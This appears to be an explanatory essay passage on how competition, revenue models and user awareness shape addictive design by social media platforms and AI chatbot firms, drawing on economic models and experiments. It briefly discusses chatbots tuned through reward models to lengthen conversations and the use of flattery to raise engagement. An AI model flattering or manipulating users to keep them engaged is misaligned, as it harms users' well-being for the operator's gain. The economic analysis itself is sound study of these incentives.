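In the worked example, the user would spend the whole evening online even if nothing were addictive. Making a service more addictive can't lengthen the evening, so a firm can gain from it only by taking time from its rival. Ichihashi and Kim prove that when attention is scarce in this way, the user is always better off with a monopolist than with two competing firms.

The result reverses when attention is plentiful. A monopolist can then lengthen sessions by making its service more addictive, and will do so until the user gets nothing from it. A firm with a rival may have to stop sooner, because the user can drop its service and spend more time on the rival's.

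Ichihashi and Kim plot a case that uses the same utility function and subtracts 0.5 for each unit of attention the user spends. If there were a single service and it weren't addictive, the user would spend only 0.69 units on it. The table gives values calculated for three attention limits.

| Attention limit, *A* | One firm: addictiveness | One firm: user's net utility | Two firms: addictiveness | Two firms: user's net utility |
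|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.050 | 0.112 |
| 1 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.163 | 0.072 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0 | 0.307 | 0 |

Competition starts to help the user when the limit on their attention exceeds about 0.81. Once the limit reaches 2, competition makes no difference, because the user has enough attention to use each service as much as if the other didn't exist. Each firm then behaves like a monopolist.

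In that last case, if one of the two firms drops to *d* = 0, the time it gets falls from 1 to 0.69. This 31% loss is larger than the one in the worked example, but the rival gains nothing from it, and a monopolist would lose just as much. So restraint can greatly reduce the time a firm gets even when competition isn't the cause, and a firm in this position would be wrong to blame its rivals.

The argument so far applies to features that make a service worse. Other features make it both more useful and more engaging, as when a chatbot gets better at math. Ichihashi and Kim show that competition over these features always benefits users, however scarce attention is. But a single update can include both kinds of feature, as OpenAI found with HH.

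### How scarce attention is

Ichihashi and Kim point out that *A* can stand for how far addictive features can lengthen total use, as well as for the literal hours in an evening. If these features can barely lengthen total use, firms mostly take users' time from each other.

There is good evidence that social media apps take time from each other. Much of it appears in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the government's claim that Meta holds a monopoly. The court noted that people rarely replace one free app entirely with another, so the firms compete over which app people open in a spare moment and how long they stay. This is close to how users multi-home in the model.

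When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans used Instagram 58% or 72% more than at the same time on earlier weekends, depending on the measure. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60% more time on Facebook. Time on Facebook hadn't changed in a weighted average of other countries built to match India's earlier pattern of use.

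Making an app slightly more addictive is a much smaller change than removing it. Mulock, who criticized the ruling in the publication ProMarket, objects that an outage or ban resembles an infinite price increase and so is weak evidence of how people respond to small changes. Mulock also argues that two products aren't substitutes just because time spent on one reduces time spent on the other. Someone who adopts a puppy may spend less time at the gym, but that doesn't stop the gym from raising its fees. This objection is strong against the court's market definition but weaker here, because a firm that sells ads loses money when its users spend their time elsewhere, whether or not an economist would call the alternative a substitute.

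*Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods* (Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues, 2026) uses an experiment that Meta commissioned for the case to study more directly what people do instead of using Facebook and Instagram. The experiment paid people $4 for each hour they cut from their use of one of the two apps. According to the Becker Friedman Institute, the research center that published the study, 39% of the time cut from Facebook and 29% of the time cut from Instagram went to offline activities such as sleep, work and seeing people. Only 6% of the Facebook time went to Instagram or Snapchat.

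Total screen time is therefore not fixed. If a more addictive Facebook drew its extra hours from the same places, well over a third would come from people's offline lives and the rest from a wide range of apps. No single restrained competitor would lose many of those hours, whereas in the two-firm example they all come from the restrained firm.

So far, attention seems even less scarce for chatbots. The Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) describes an analysis of worldwide mobile-app use from May 2023 to December 2025. Every major model release coincided with growth across the whole market, and there was little evidence that one assistant gained at another's expense. In early 2026, when many people moved to Claude in protest at OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI's active user count stayed roughly flat while Anthropic's rose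 sharply.

A flat count in a fast-growing market may still mean a loss, since OpenAI might otherwise have grown. The researchers also warn that the conditions behind this coexistence are temporary. OpenAI declared its "Code Orange" over competitive pressure in October 2025, during the period they studied. So managers can feel that rivals are taking their users even while the market grows.

### If people use only one service

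The case against competition depends on users being able to join more than one service, which is called multi-homing. Ichihashi and Kim find that when two or more services compete but each user can join only one, addictiveness falls to zero.

When a user chooses only one service, a firm gets all of the user's attention or none, so it can no longer gain by taking part of the user's time. The user picks the service that offers the most utility. Suppose both firms set *d* = 0.168. Either one could win the user by dropping to 0.16, and its rival would then have to go lower, until both reached zero, as in a price war. A firm must therefore show restraint to keep any attention, even though restraint would lose it a quarter of its attention if people used both services.

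Chatbot users could be more likely than video app users to stick with one service (single-homing), because someone who has told one assistant about their work and family may not want to start again with another. But people who stay for that reason may also put up with more before they leave. The single-homing result assumes that users compare the services freely at the start, before they have built up any such history.

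### When firms would gain from a shared cap

In the model so far, making a service more addictive costs a firm nothing. Ichihashi and Kim also study a version in which each firm pays *κγ*(*d*) for addictiveness *d*, where *γ* rises ever more steeply with *d* and *κ* scales the cost. Competition can then resemble an arms race, in which firms spend money to take users' time from each other but end up with the same shares of it as before.

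They would then all earn more under a shared cap on addictiveness, provided that *κ* is above some threshold. Below the threshold, addictiveness costs the firms so little that they would jointly prefer more of it than they choose when competing, because it increases total use. When attention is scarce enough, the threshold is zero, so any positive cost gives firms some reason to want a cap.

The worked example shows how large that reason might be. Let *γ* = *d*²/2. A firm that raises *d* slightly gains half the increase in attention, so it stops raising *d* when *κd* = 1/2, or at *d* = 0.168 if that comes first. The table gives the resulting profits if a unit of attention earns 1. If *d* were capped at zero, each firm would earn 0.5 in every row.

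| Cost parameter, *κ* | Addictiveness | Each firm's spending on it | Profit without a cap | Gain from a cap at zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.494 | 0.006 |
| 3 | 0.167 | 0.042 | 0.458 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.168 | 0.014 | 0.486 | 0.014 |
| 0.1 | 0.168 | 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.001 |

*Addictive Platform Design* (Banchio, Decarolis and colleagues, 2026) notes that generative AI can make harmful but engaging content cheaper to produce. Combined with the model, this suggests that cheaper production could weaken firms' interest in a cap, though neither paper draws that inference. When *κ* falls from 3 to 0.1, the harm to the user stays about the same, but the firms' gain from ending the arms race almost disappears. They would then have little reason to negotiate a cap or support a law that imposed one.

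The inference holds only if addictiveness is already fairly cheap. When *κ* falls from 20 to 3, the firms spend more on the arms race, and their interest in a cap grows. It isn't clear where AI firms are on this scale. What matters is the cost relative to what attention earns, so a chatbot maker that starts selling ads moves down the table even if its technical costs don't change. (In the same model, a firm that earns only a flat fee has no reason to be addictive at all.)

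A cap also has to limit addictiveness itself, as it does in the model, because a limit on the user's total time would leave firms competing for the time that remained.

### What the model leaves out

In Ichihashi and Kim's model, the firms are identical and a single user represents everyone. Real users differ, so a restrained firm might keep the people who care most about their time and lose the rest. That could be better or worse for the firm than losing a quarter of every user's evening, depending on which group brings in more money from advertising or subscriptions.

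The model also leaves out network effects, so a service's value to a user doesn't depend on how many others use it. On a social network, a firm that lost time to a rival would have fewer posts and replies to offer, so it could lose still more time. The 38% share would then be too optimistic. People don't usually go to a chatbot to find their friends, but a chatbot firm that lost time could face a similar risk because it would have less data to train on. Chai's reward models improved as the company trained them on more conversations.

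The most doubtful assumption is that the user foresees the effects of addictive design and refuses a service that does more harm than good. Ichihashi and Kim say their model suits people who know they are susceptible and stay away as a precaution. In the worked example, only this foresight keeps the rival from raising *d* above 0.240. If the user joined both services without noticing the harm, but still divided the evening the same way, the restrained firm's share of attention would be (1 − *d*)/2 for any *d* the rival chose, falling to zero at *d* = 1.

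## What changes when some users overlook the harm

Many people choose an app without thinking about what it will do to them. Banchio and colleagues model a market with naive users, who overlook harmful effects when choosing a service, and aware users, who consider them. If few users are aware, the leading firm exploits the naive ones, and would do so even without a rival. If enough are aware, the leading firm holds back, and a more restrained rival may get no customers.

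### Two firms and two kinds of user

An incumbent and an entrant simultaneously choose *h*, the share of harmful content they show, from 0 to 1. Each user then joins one service or neither. Harmful content, such as a stream of posts on divisive issues that leaves people anxious, lowers users' well-being but makes them stay longer, which earns the firm more.

The incumbent has the better service, perhaps because it has more data, so everyone prefers it when both firms choose the same *h*. A share *ρ* of users are aware. The rest are naive, and harmful content never puts them off joining. Some may not know about the harm, while others may believe it only happens to other people or care little about harm that arrives later. Awareness affects which service people join, but not how much time they spend there.

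In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition eliminated addictive design when each person could use only one service. That result relied on every user being aware of the harm.

### A worked example

Suppose a user's true utility is 1 − 2*h* with the incumbent, 0.8 − 2*h* with the entrant and 0 with neither. A firm earns 1 + *h* from each user, so a service with only harmful content earns twice as much per user as one with none. Naive users ignore the 2*h*, so they always join the incumbent.

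If the incumbent shows only harmful content, it keeps just the naive users and earns 2(1 − *ρ*). To be sure of keeping the aware users too, it must be as good for them as an entrant with no harmful content. This requires 1 − 2*h* = 0.8, or *h* = 0.1. The incumbent then serves everyone and earns 1.1, which is more than 2(1 − *ρ*) if *ρ* is above 0.45.

A monopolist could keep the aware users while offering them less, because their only alternative would be to stay away. It could raise *h* to 0.5, where their utility reaches zero, and earn 1.5. That is more than 2(1 − *ρ*) if *ρ* is above 0.25.

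These two thresholds, 0.25 and 0.45, divide the market into three regimes. The table gives an example of each.

| Aware users | Incumbent's *h* | Entrant's *h* | Naive users' utility | Aware users' utility | Average utility | Average with no entrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.4 | −1 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| 35% | 1 (86% of the time) or 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.4 | −0.83 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0 |
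| 50% | 0.1 | 0 (no users) | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

When 20% of users are aware of the harm, they join the entrant, which shows them as much harmful content as they will tolerate before giving up on both services. The incumbent shows only harmful content, as it would if the entrant didn't exist. If the incumbent cut *h* to 0.1, its revenue would fall from 1.6 to 1.1, but not because of its rival, since its share of users would rise from 80% to 100%.

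When 35% of users are aware of the harm, no pair of fixed choices is stable. If the incumbent sets *h* = 0.5 to keep everyone, the entrant can take the aware users by setting *h* just below 0.4. The incumbent then does better by giving up the aware users and showing only harmful content. That lets the entrant raise *h* back to 0.4, but then the incumbent can win the aware users back by setting *h* just below 0.5. In equilibrium, both firms randomize their choice of *h*, so neither can predict and exploit the other's choice.

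Users would be better off on average with a monopolist in this middle regime, because a monopolist would moderate its service to keep everyone. Competition pushes the incumbent toward harm here only because the rival makes aware users too expensive to keep.

The share of users who must be aware of the harm before the incumbent limits it depends on how much harmful content adds to revenue. If it added at most 10% instead of 100%, the incumbent would choose *h* = 0.1 once just over 8% of users were aware. In Banchio and colleagues' illustration, a fully harmful service keeps people a third longer than a harmless one, and the threshold is about 14%. Chai's experiments raised retention by 12% to 30%, so if gains of that size are typical, a fairly small minority of aware users could lead a chatbot firm to limit harmful content.

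### When a better rival makes things worse

When aware users leave the incumbent for a healthier entrant, the incumbent no longer has a reason to limit harmful content, so it shows more of it to the users who remain. The aware users then have no good alternative to the entrant, so the entrant can show them more harmful content too. Banchio and colleagues prove that, with users' preferences held fixed, average welfare is higher in any equilibrium where everyone stays with the incumbent than in one where some join the entrant, however small the incumbent's advantage is.

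Improving the entrant's service can trigger such an exodus. Suppose 46% of users are aware. In the example, everyone starts with the incumbent and gets 0.8. If the entrant's service improves to be worth 0.84 without harmful content, the incumbent has to match it, and everyone gains. But if the entrant reaches 0.85, the incumbent would have to cut *h* to 0.075 to be sure of keeping the aware users. It would then earn 1.075, less than the 1.08 it could earn from the naive users alone, so it lets the aware users leave.

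Both firms therefore start to randomize. Naive users' expected utility drops from 0.84 to −0.57, and aware users' drops to 0.36, so a tiny improvement in the entrant makes both groups much worse off. At 46%, this market is very close to the threshold, and in most markets such a small improvement wouldn't have this effect.

*Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* (Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein, 2022) argues that lowering barriers to entry could help social media users by increasing competition. In the example, this holds if half of users are aware of the harm, because a better entrant then always forces the incumbent to improve. If only 20% are aware, a better entrant just shows more harmful content to the same people.

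Even a loose cap on harmful content can shift the market the other way, toward less harmful content. Suppose 35% of users are aware and no firm may set *h* above 0.6. The incumbent can then earn at most 0.65 × 1.6 = 1.04 by exploiting the naive users, but 1.1 by serving everyone at *h* = 0.1, far below the cap.

### The firm with no customers

When half of users are aware, the entrant shows no harmful content and has no customers. But users get 0.8 instead of 0 because the entrant is in the market. If it closed, the incumbent would raise *h* from 0.1 to 0.5. A restrained firm can therefore improve the market even if it fails commercially, so its market share would be a very bad measure of its influence.

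A firm that refused on principle to show any harmful content would have customers only if the incumbent left its own service unchanged. If 20% of users were aware of the harm, the firm would serve all of those users and earn 29% less than it would at *h* = 0.4. Many firms could survive that, but the incumbent would carry on as before. If 50% were aware, the incumbent would moderate its service just enough to take every customer.

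The model doesn't cover who would pay to keep a firm running without customers. Banchio and colleagues warn that an entrant with substantial fixed costs might leave, which would hurt users. A nonprofit or a company with another source of income might keep such a service going. A firm that could enter quickly might do just as well, if the incumbent took the threat seriously.

### How many users are naive

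The best evidence on this comes from studies with other aims. In an experiment that began in 2020, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (*Digital Addiction*, 2021) recruited about 2,000 American adults and installed an app on their phones to record their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. They randomly assigned two treatments.

The first treatment paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They cut 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, since using the apps less during the payment period led people to use them less afterward.

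The second treatment let people set daily time limits, most of which they couldn't override immediately. Nobody paid them to do this, but 78% set limits that constrained them and kept using the limits until the end. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day. Participants valued being able to set limits for three weeks at an average of $4.20.

Allcott and colleagues combined the two results in an economic model and estimated that self-control problems, amplified by habit, cause 31% of use. A later summary, *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), puts this at 48 minutes a day, though it is less than 10 minutes for 22% of participants and more than 100 for 13%.

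People who want to limit their own use know they have a problem. The control group also predicted its future use with an average error of only about 4%. So on a narrow definition of naivety, most people aren't very naive.

Participants' behavior looks more naive than their predictions. They learned about the payments for cutting back three weeks in advance and correctly predicted that cutting back would change their habits. Someone who acted on this knowledge would have started early to make the paid reduction easier. Participants cut back early by only 12% as much as the study's model predicts for people who fully act on what they know about habit. In Banchio and colleagues' model, someone who knows about a harm but ignores it when choosing a service counts as naive.

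People in the experiment never had to choose between a more and a less addictive service, so we can't infer *ρ* from it. Someone fully aware of their weakness for Instagram might respond by setting a time limit, which doesn't help a restrained competitor. The participants were also volunteers in the first months of the pandemic, before short videos were so widespread. The researchers guided them through setting the limits, which probably increased the effect.

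People can overuse a product and still be better off with it than without it. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year, while individual platforms give them benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion. If these figures are right, the typical user is much better off than the naive users in the example, whose utility is −1.

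### Aware but trapped

Those estimates of benefits are based on how much people value a platform that everyone around them already uses. *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that also measured whether more than 1,000 American college students wanted the platform to exist. The researchers tied the students' answers to real offers of money.

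TikTok users wanted an average of $55 to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. But they would have paid $24 to have all participating students at their university deactivate, themselves included. For Instagram, the figures were $47 and $6. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap, in which people feel pressure to use a product they would prefer didn't exist.

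60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on having the platform on campus. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without it. The large gap between the two TikTok figures suggests that we should be wary of any exact figure for how many people are trapped. Among users who wanted the platform gone, fear of missing out was the most common reason for staying, given by 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok. Only 5% of users wanted a maps app gone, which the researchers included for comparison.

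TikTok users still wanted $39 to leave when they knew the researchers would ask the other participants to leave too. So the average user would stay even if some others left, but would pay to have everyone leave. This is much like a prisoner's dilemma among users instead of firms.

A restrained rival gains little more from trapped users than from naive ones, because trapped users may want a healthier service but won't move to it alone. Banchio and colleagues find similar results in a version of their model where some users are captive to the incumbent instead of naive. The relevant *ρ* is therefore the share of people who would leave because of the harm, which could be much smaller than the share who know about it.

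Traps also let a firm gain users by making life worse for people who don't use its product. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that TikTok hides comments and X hides full threads from people without an account. Chatbots probably trap fewer people this way, because someone who doesn't use one isn't missing their friends' posts. Their study covered only college students, and older people may worry less about missing out.

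### Whether a healthier service can enter

The entrant in Banchio and colleagues' model has a worse product and cannot charge for restraint. *If It's Enraging, it is Engaging* (Bhargava, 2023) models a restrained firm without those disadvantages. A free platform chooses how addictive to be, while a rival with equally good content avoids addictive design and charges a fee. A share *κ* of users like addictive design and always choose the free platform. The others dislike it to varying degrees, and if the content is good enough, the two firms split them equally. With *κ* at 20%, the restrained firm then gets 40% of the market.

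Bhargava concludes that this competition also makes the free platform less addictive, but by the paper's formulas that is true only if users value the content highly enough. For example, if *κ* is 0.2, and the strength of users' dislike of addictive design and the difficulty of making money from it are both 1, the free platform chooses an addictiveness of 1.5 when it has a rival. Without a rival, it would choose 2.5 if the content were worth 2 to each user, but 1.25 if it were worth 1. In the second case, competition makes the free platform more addictive, because the people who most dislike addictive design have left.

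Network effects also weaken the restrained firm's position. The free platform starts with 60% of users in this example, so it pulls further ahead if people prefer the service with more users.

Addictive design may even keep a restrained firm from entering the market. Banchio and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Wickelgren and Gilo that shows how addictive content can deter entry. Habit is one plausible reason. If using the incumbent's app today makes people want to return tomorrow, a newcomer has to offer more to win them over. Addictive design would then give the incumbent both longer use now and weaker rivals later. A short A/B test would measure only the longer use, so it would understate how much the incumbent would lose by showing restraint.

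### Content made for each user

Banchio and colleagues wrote their model with social media feeds in mind, but they expect generative AI to make harmful content easier to personalize and perhaps harder to recognize. If people can't recognize it, some who would have been aware will behave like naive users. If *ρ* fell from 50% to 35% in the example, the incumbent would go from *h* = 0.1 to showing only harmful content most of the time.

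Personalization could matter even more. When everyone gets the same *h*, aware users protect naive ones, because the incumbent has to moderate its service for everybody. Banchio and colleagues note that if firms can sort users by observed traits, the same competition takes place separately within each group. Suppose half of users are aware and the firms can identify them perfectly. The incumbent would give aware users *h* = 0.1 and naive users *h* = 1. Its revenue would rise from 1.1 to 1.55, and naive users' utility would fall from 0.8 to −1. Chatbot firms learn a lot about each user, so aware users may give naive ones little protection.

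AI could narrow the incumbent's lead by helping entrants catch up, provided data can move between firms. If data stays locked in, AI could widen the lead by making the incumbent's own data more valuable. But an entrant that catches up doesn't always help users, as in the case where 46% of them were aware of the harm.

### Learning and divided time

Firms and users in the model make their choices only once, so naive users never learn from experience. Real users do learn, and they warn each other, as ChatGPT's users did within days of HH's release. If experience makes naive users aware of the harm, a firm that exploits them gradually loses the people it profits from. It is unclear how quickly this happens, because habit and fear of missing out can keep people on a service they know is bad for them.

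The model is also a poor guide to competition for people's time. Banchio and colleagues find that their main results still hold if users can join both services, but in that version nobody spends time on both. It therefore omits the loss a restrained firm suffers in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where people keep using its service but spend more of their time on its rival's. A real firm could lose some of its aware users' time and also fail to attract any naive users.

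## How revenue and switching change the cost of restraint

In most of the models so far, every extra minute of use brings in extra revenue. That assumption suits a video app, but AI firms earn money in several ways. OpenAI lists four: advertising, consumer subscriptions, contracts with businesses, and fees that developers pay each time their software uses a model. The firm also has to spend money on computing power for every reply. When an extra hour of use brings in less than it costs, restraint saves the firm money.

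### What an extra hour earns

Suppose someone spends an extra hour with a chatbot and gets 40 replies, each costing the firm 0.2 cents to generate. The hour then costs the firm 8 cents. These prices are invented, but they show how much depends on how a firm charges.

| How the firm charges | Extra revenue | Extra profit |
|---|---|---|
| Ads: one with every fifth reply, at 2 cents each | 16 cents | 8 cents |
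| Flat subscription: $20 a month | 0 | −8 cents |
| Pay-per-use: 0.5 cents a reply | 20 cents | 12 cents |
| Business contract: fixed fee per employee | 0 | −8 cents |

Pay-per-use pricing seems to give AI firms the strongest reason to maximize use, but customers can see what they are charged. A supplier might profit from a model that writes needlessly long answers until developers compare what each supplier charges for a finished task. With a business contract, the employer pays and the employees use the product, so the employer has little reason to renew a chatbot that makes employees' conversations longer than they need to be.

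A flat fee gives a weaker guarantee than the table suggests, because the firm needs people to renew. If a subscriber uses the chatbot for 20 hours a month, the firm makes $18.40 a month after computing costs. If 10% of subscribers cancel each month, the average subscriber brings in $184 in total. If the firm then makes the chatbot more engaging and use rises to 30 hours, monthly profit falls to $17.60. The firm still earns more per subscriber overall if monthly cancellations fall from 10% to below about 9.6%.

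A subscription firm might still want an engaging product, but it would aim for renewals rather than hours of use. At Chai, the reward model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least, so these two aims can lead to quite different chatbots.

At these prices, a subscriber would have to chat for 250 hours a month before the firm lost money. But if a ten-second video clip costs 5 cents to generate, an hour of clips made for a single viewer costs $18, and the subscriber uses up the monthly fee in 67 minutes. Ads at 16 cents an hour wouldn't come close to covering that cost. The firm can greatly reduce the cost per viewer by showing the same clip to thousands of people, but then it loses the advantage of making content for each person. (OpenAI has closed Sora, its app for generated video.) This kind of restraint comes from the price of computing, so it would weaken as computing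 got cheaper.

### Fees and addictive design

Ichihashi and Kim also analyze a version of their model in which firms charge a fee for access and earn nothing from attention. Each firm can charge as much as the user would lose by giving up its service. Addictive design makes the service worth less to the user, which lowers the fee the firm can charge, so every firm sets addictiveness to zero.

Users may still be better off with the free, addictive services. In the earlier example, where a user divides one evening between two services, two non-addictive services are worth 0.787 together and one alone is worth 0.632, so each firm can charge the difference, 0.155. The table shows what the user has left after any fees.

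| Number of firms | Free services that sell attention | Services that charge a fee |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.632 | 0 |
| Two | 0.565 | 0.477 |

Ichihashi and Kim prove that with two or more firms and a fixed total amount of attention, the user is always better off with the free services than without them. This is because someone who drops one addictive service gets a lot out of spending the extra time on the others. The user's threat to leave is therefore stronger, and each firm has to offer a better deal to keep the user.

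The result holds only if attention is scarce and the user foresees the harm. In the earlier example with plentiful attention, the user ends up with nothing either way. A user who doesn't foresee the harm would accept free services that are far more addictive, and could easily end up worse off than someone paying 0.155 for a harmless one.

Ichihashi and Kim don't analyze a market in which one firm charges a fee and its rival sells attention, but the same example can be extended to one. The rival sets its addictiveness to 0.240, as it did earlier against a restrained firm. The user gets 0.632 from the two services before paying the fee and 0.532 from the rival alone, so the subscription firm can charge at most 0.100. Because the rival is addictive, this is about a third less than the firm could charge if both firms charged fees. The firm can't recover the lost revenue by making its own service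 addictive, because that would lower the fee further.

Ichihashi and Kim suggest that a firm could commit itself to less addictive design by charging a fee. The commitment lasts only while the firm doesn't also sell its users' attention. OpenAI now shows ads on Go, a cheap paid plan, as well as on its free plan.

### Competition over ads

Most people start on a free plan, so a firm that wants subscribers has to decide how to treat people who don't yet pay. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines*, model an AI service that decides, question by question, whether to put an ad in its answer. An ad earns money now. An answer without one earns nothing, but it makes the user more likely to come back and, after enough good experiences, to subscribe. Both answers cost the same to generate. The service should therefore show the ad when

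ad revenue × chance the user reads the answer ≥ *β* × (future value without the ad − future value with it)

where *β*, a number below 1, reflects how much the firm cares about the future.

Competition affects the chance that the user reads the answer instead of going elsewhere. That chance follows the same formula as a reward model's predictions, with the appeal of the answer and of the alternative in place of the two scores. If the two are equally appealing and the alternative then gains one point, the chance falls from 50% to 27%. An ad that earns 2 cents when the user reads the answer is then worth about half a cent on average, down from 1 cent. As ads lose value, the service shows fewer of them and puts more effort into winning subscribers.

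The right-hand side of the rule is less certain. Stronger rivals also make it less likely that a free user will stay long enough to subscribe, which reduces the future advantage of ad-free answers. Zhang and colleagues assume that this advantage doesn't shrink as competition grows, and their conclusion rests partly on that assumption. It is easier to accept in their main model, where subscribers never leave, so rivals can't take that income. An appendix lets subscribers cancel after bad experiences, but not because a rival has improved. Only one firm in the model makes decisions, so rivals can't respond by dropping their own ads.

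In simulations with 500 users over 20 periods, a service that always showed ads earned more at first but lost users and was slower to gain subscribers. Switching to ad-free answers later didn't make up for this. The simulations illustrate the argument but don't test it, because the model assumes that ads drive people away.

Even if competition drives out ads, firms may still try to increase engagement. In the model, each ad-free answer people read brings them closer to subscribing, so a firm wants its free users to use the product more. Flattery is one way to get them to do so.

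### Where the firms stand

OpenAI has moved toward ads while competition has intensified. According to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*, ChatGPT's ads launched in February 2026 and are now available in 83 countries, up from 63 in September. The number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000. Competition alone hasn't kept ads out, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' model, since it also favors ads when they pay well enough.

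The ads reach people who mostly use ChatGPT for things other than work. Using OpenAI's data, Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that about three quarters of requests on the free plan and 58% of those on Go were unrelated to work in September. Across all consumer plans, the share of requests related to work had fallen from 51.6% in July 2024 to 32.2%.

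It is less clear how much OpenAI gains from longer conversations. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a system that uses several messages to infer what a user wants, then runs an auction among advertisers. More messages can reveal more about what someone might buy, but five minutes spent comparing laptops is probably worth more to advertisers than an hour spent discussing a breakup. In this respect ChatGPT is more like a search engine than a video feed, so OpenAI has less to gain than a video platform from keeping people talking.

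Ad revenue per user is also still small. An annual rate of $3 billion, spread over more than a billion weekly users, comes to less than $3 per user, compared with about $66 a year for each of Meta's daily users. One subscriber at $20 a month pays as much as ads bring in from 80 ChatGPT users, so an ad-free rival could match OpenAI's ad revenue per user if going without ads persuaded one more user in 80 to subscribe. This ignores the cost of serving subscribers, who tend to use more computing power. Ad revenue may well grow, but MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) noted that advertising agencies had been complaining in August that the ads weren't performing, and EconoTimes questioned whether the pace after Cyber Monday would last.

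Anthropic has said that Claude will stay ad-free and has used this pledge in its marketing. Zhang and colleagues cite a February 2026 Reuters report that Anthropic had bought Super Bowl commercials attacking OpenAI over ads in ChatGPT. Claude's user numbers rose sharply around that time, but people were also protesting OpenAI's Pentagon deal, so it is hard to tell how much the pledge helped.

Google has made no such promise for Gemini. Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*, reports that Google DeepMind is hiring an engineering director to bring ads to the Gemini app. The ads would draw on several messages in a conversation, much as OpenAI's do. Google has already tested ads in AI Mode, the chatbot-like version of its search engine.

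User growth so far doesn't show that ads drive people away in large numbers. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reports that the ad-free Gemini app grew by just over half in the year to October. ChatGPT grew from about 700 million users in September 2025 to more than a billion a week by the end of August 2026, and it carried ads for roughly the last half of that period. The two firms count users differently, and both were releasing better models throughout, so the comparison can rule out a large loss of users from ChatGPT but not a modest one.

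### Staying, leaving and using several

Whether people reward restraint also depends on how easily they can switch products. There is little direct evidence on this for AI assistants, but the models discussed earlier give some idea of why it matters.

An assistant that remembers a user's job, family and unfinished projects can give better answers than a new one. In the earlier market where half of users were aware of harmful content, the incumbent kept everyone by limiting that content to 10%. If switching to the entrant now lowers each user's utility by 0.2, because they have to explain everything again, the incumbent can raise the harmful share to 20% without losing anyone, and users' utility falls from 0.8 to 0.6. If users could take their assistant's memory with them, the incumbent would have to return to 10% to keep everyone.

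Memory protects a restrained firm in the same way if it already has users. To win them over, a rival with a more flattering chatbot has to be better by enough to outweigh the trouble of switching. So memory may make restraint easier for an established firm but make it harder for a restrained newcomer to attract users.

Habit more consistently puts a restrained firm at a disadvantage. If assistants form habits as social media did in the experiment by Allcott and colleagues, a firm that gives up an hour of use today also loses some use next month. People who use an assistant by default, for example because it came with their phone, didn't compare it with a more restrained one.

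How people pay affects how many assistants they use. Keeping three free chatbots on a phone costs nothing, while two subscriptions at $20 a month each cost $480 a year. Fees therefore push people toward a single service, and Ichihashi and Kim find that competition for users who join only one service eliminates addictive design. A firm that relies on subscriptions is more likely to be competing for such users, and it also gains less from extra hours of use. The pressure against restraint should be strongest on free plans, where people can easily divide their time among services and where OpenAI sells its ads.

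### Agents that choose for the user

An AI agent could compare services on people's behalf by asking several for recommendations, choosing among the recommendations and remembering which services had exaggerated. In *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) model this arrangement and examine when it leaves people better off than staying with one service.

In the model, each item has a true value *v* between 0 and 1, and the service offering it reports

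*v* + *λ*(1 − *v*)

where *λ* is how much the service exaggerates. At *λ* = 0 the report is honest, and at *λ* = 1 the service claims that everything it offers is perfect. Exaggeration costs the service nothing directly.

If the agent takes reports at face value, there is an equilibrium in which every service claims perfection, because the agent would choose a service less often if it claimed less. All the reports are then identical, so the agent picks at random and the user gets the average item. Zheng and colleagues don't prove that services would reach this equilibrium. But in their simulations of artificial markets, where services learned from experience how much to exaggerate, users did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original service.

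An agent that checks credibility subtracts a correction from each report. After the user consumes an item, the agent learns its true value and updates the correction for that service:

new correction = old correction + *η* × (latest exaggeration − old correction)

A service that always exaggerates by the same amount eventually gets a score equal to its true quality. An honest service does too, so honesty brings no lasting advantage, and in the short run it is a disadvantage. For example, two services might offer items that are always worth 0.6, with one reporting 0.6 and the other claiming 1. With the settings that Zheng and colleagues use in most of their simulations, the agent's first choice is the exaggerator 98% of the time. After the user has tried the exaggerator ten times, the agent still chooses it about 61% of the time.

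The agent learns about a service only by using it, so more services mean more learning. Zheng and colleagues prove that the expected benefit, averaged over all users, is at least as high as if everyone had stayed put once the number of uses per user reaches

*n*Ψ/(*G* − *δ*/2*ν*)

Here *n* is the number of services, *G* is what users would gain on average if every report were accurate, *δ* is how much any service's exaggeration varies, and *ν* is how random the agent's choices are. Ψ measures how much experience the agent needs with each service and is about 13.4 with the same settings (*η* = 0.2 and *ν* = 0.1). If *G* is 0.1 and exaggeration never varies, the agent needs about 540 uses to choose among 4 services and about 2,100 to choose among 16. The guarantee no longer holds if exaggeration varies by even 0.02.

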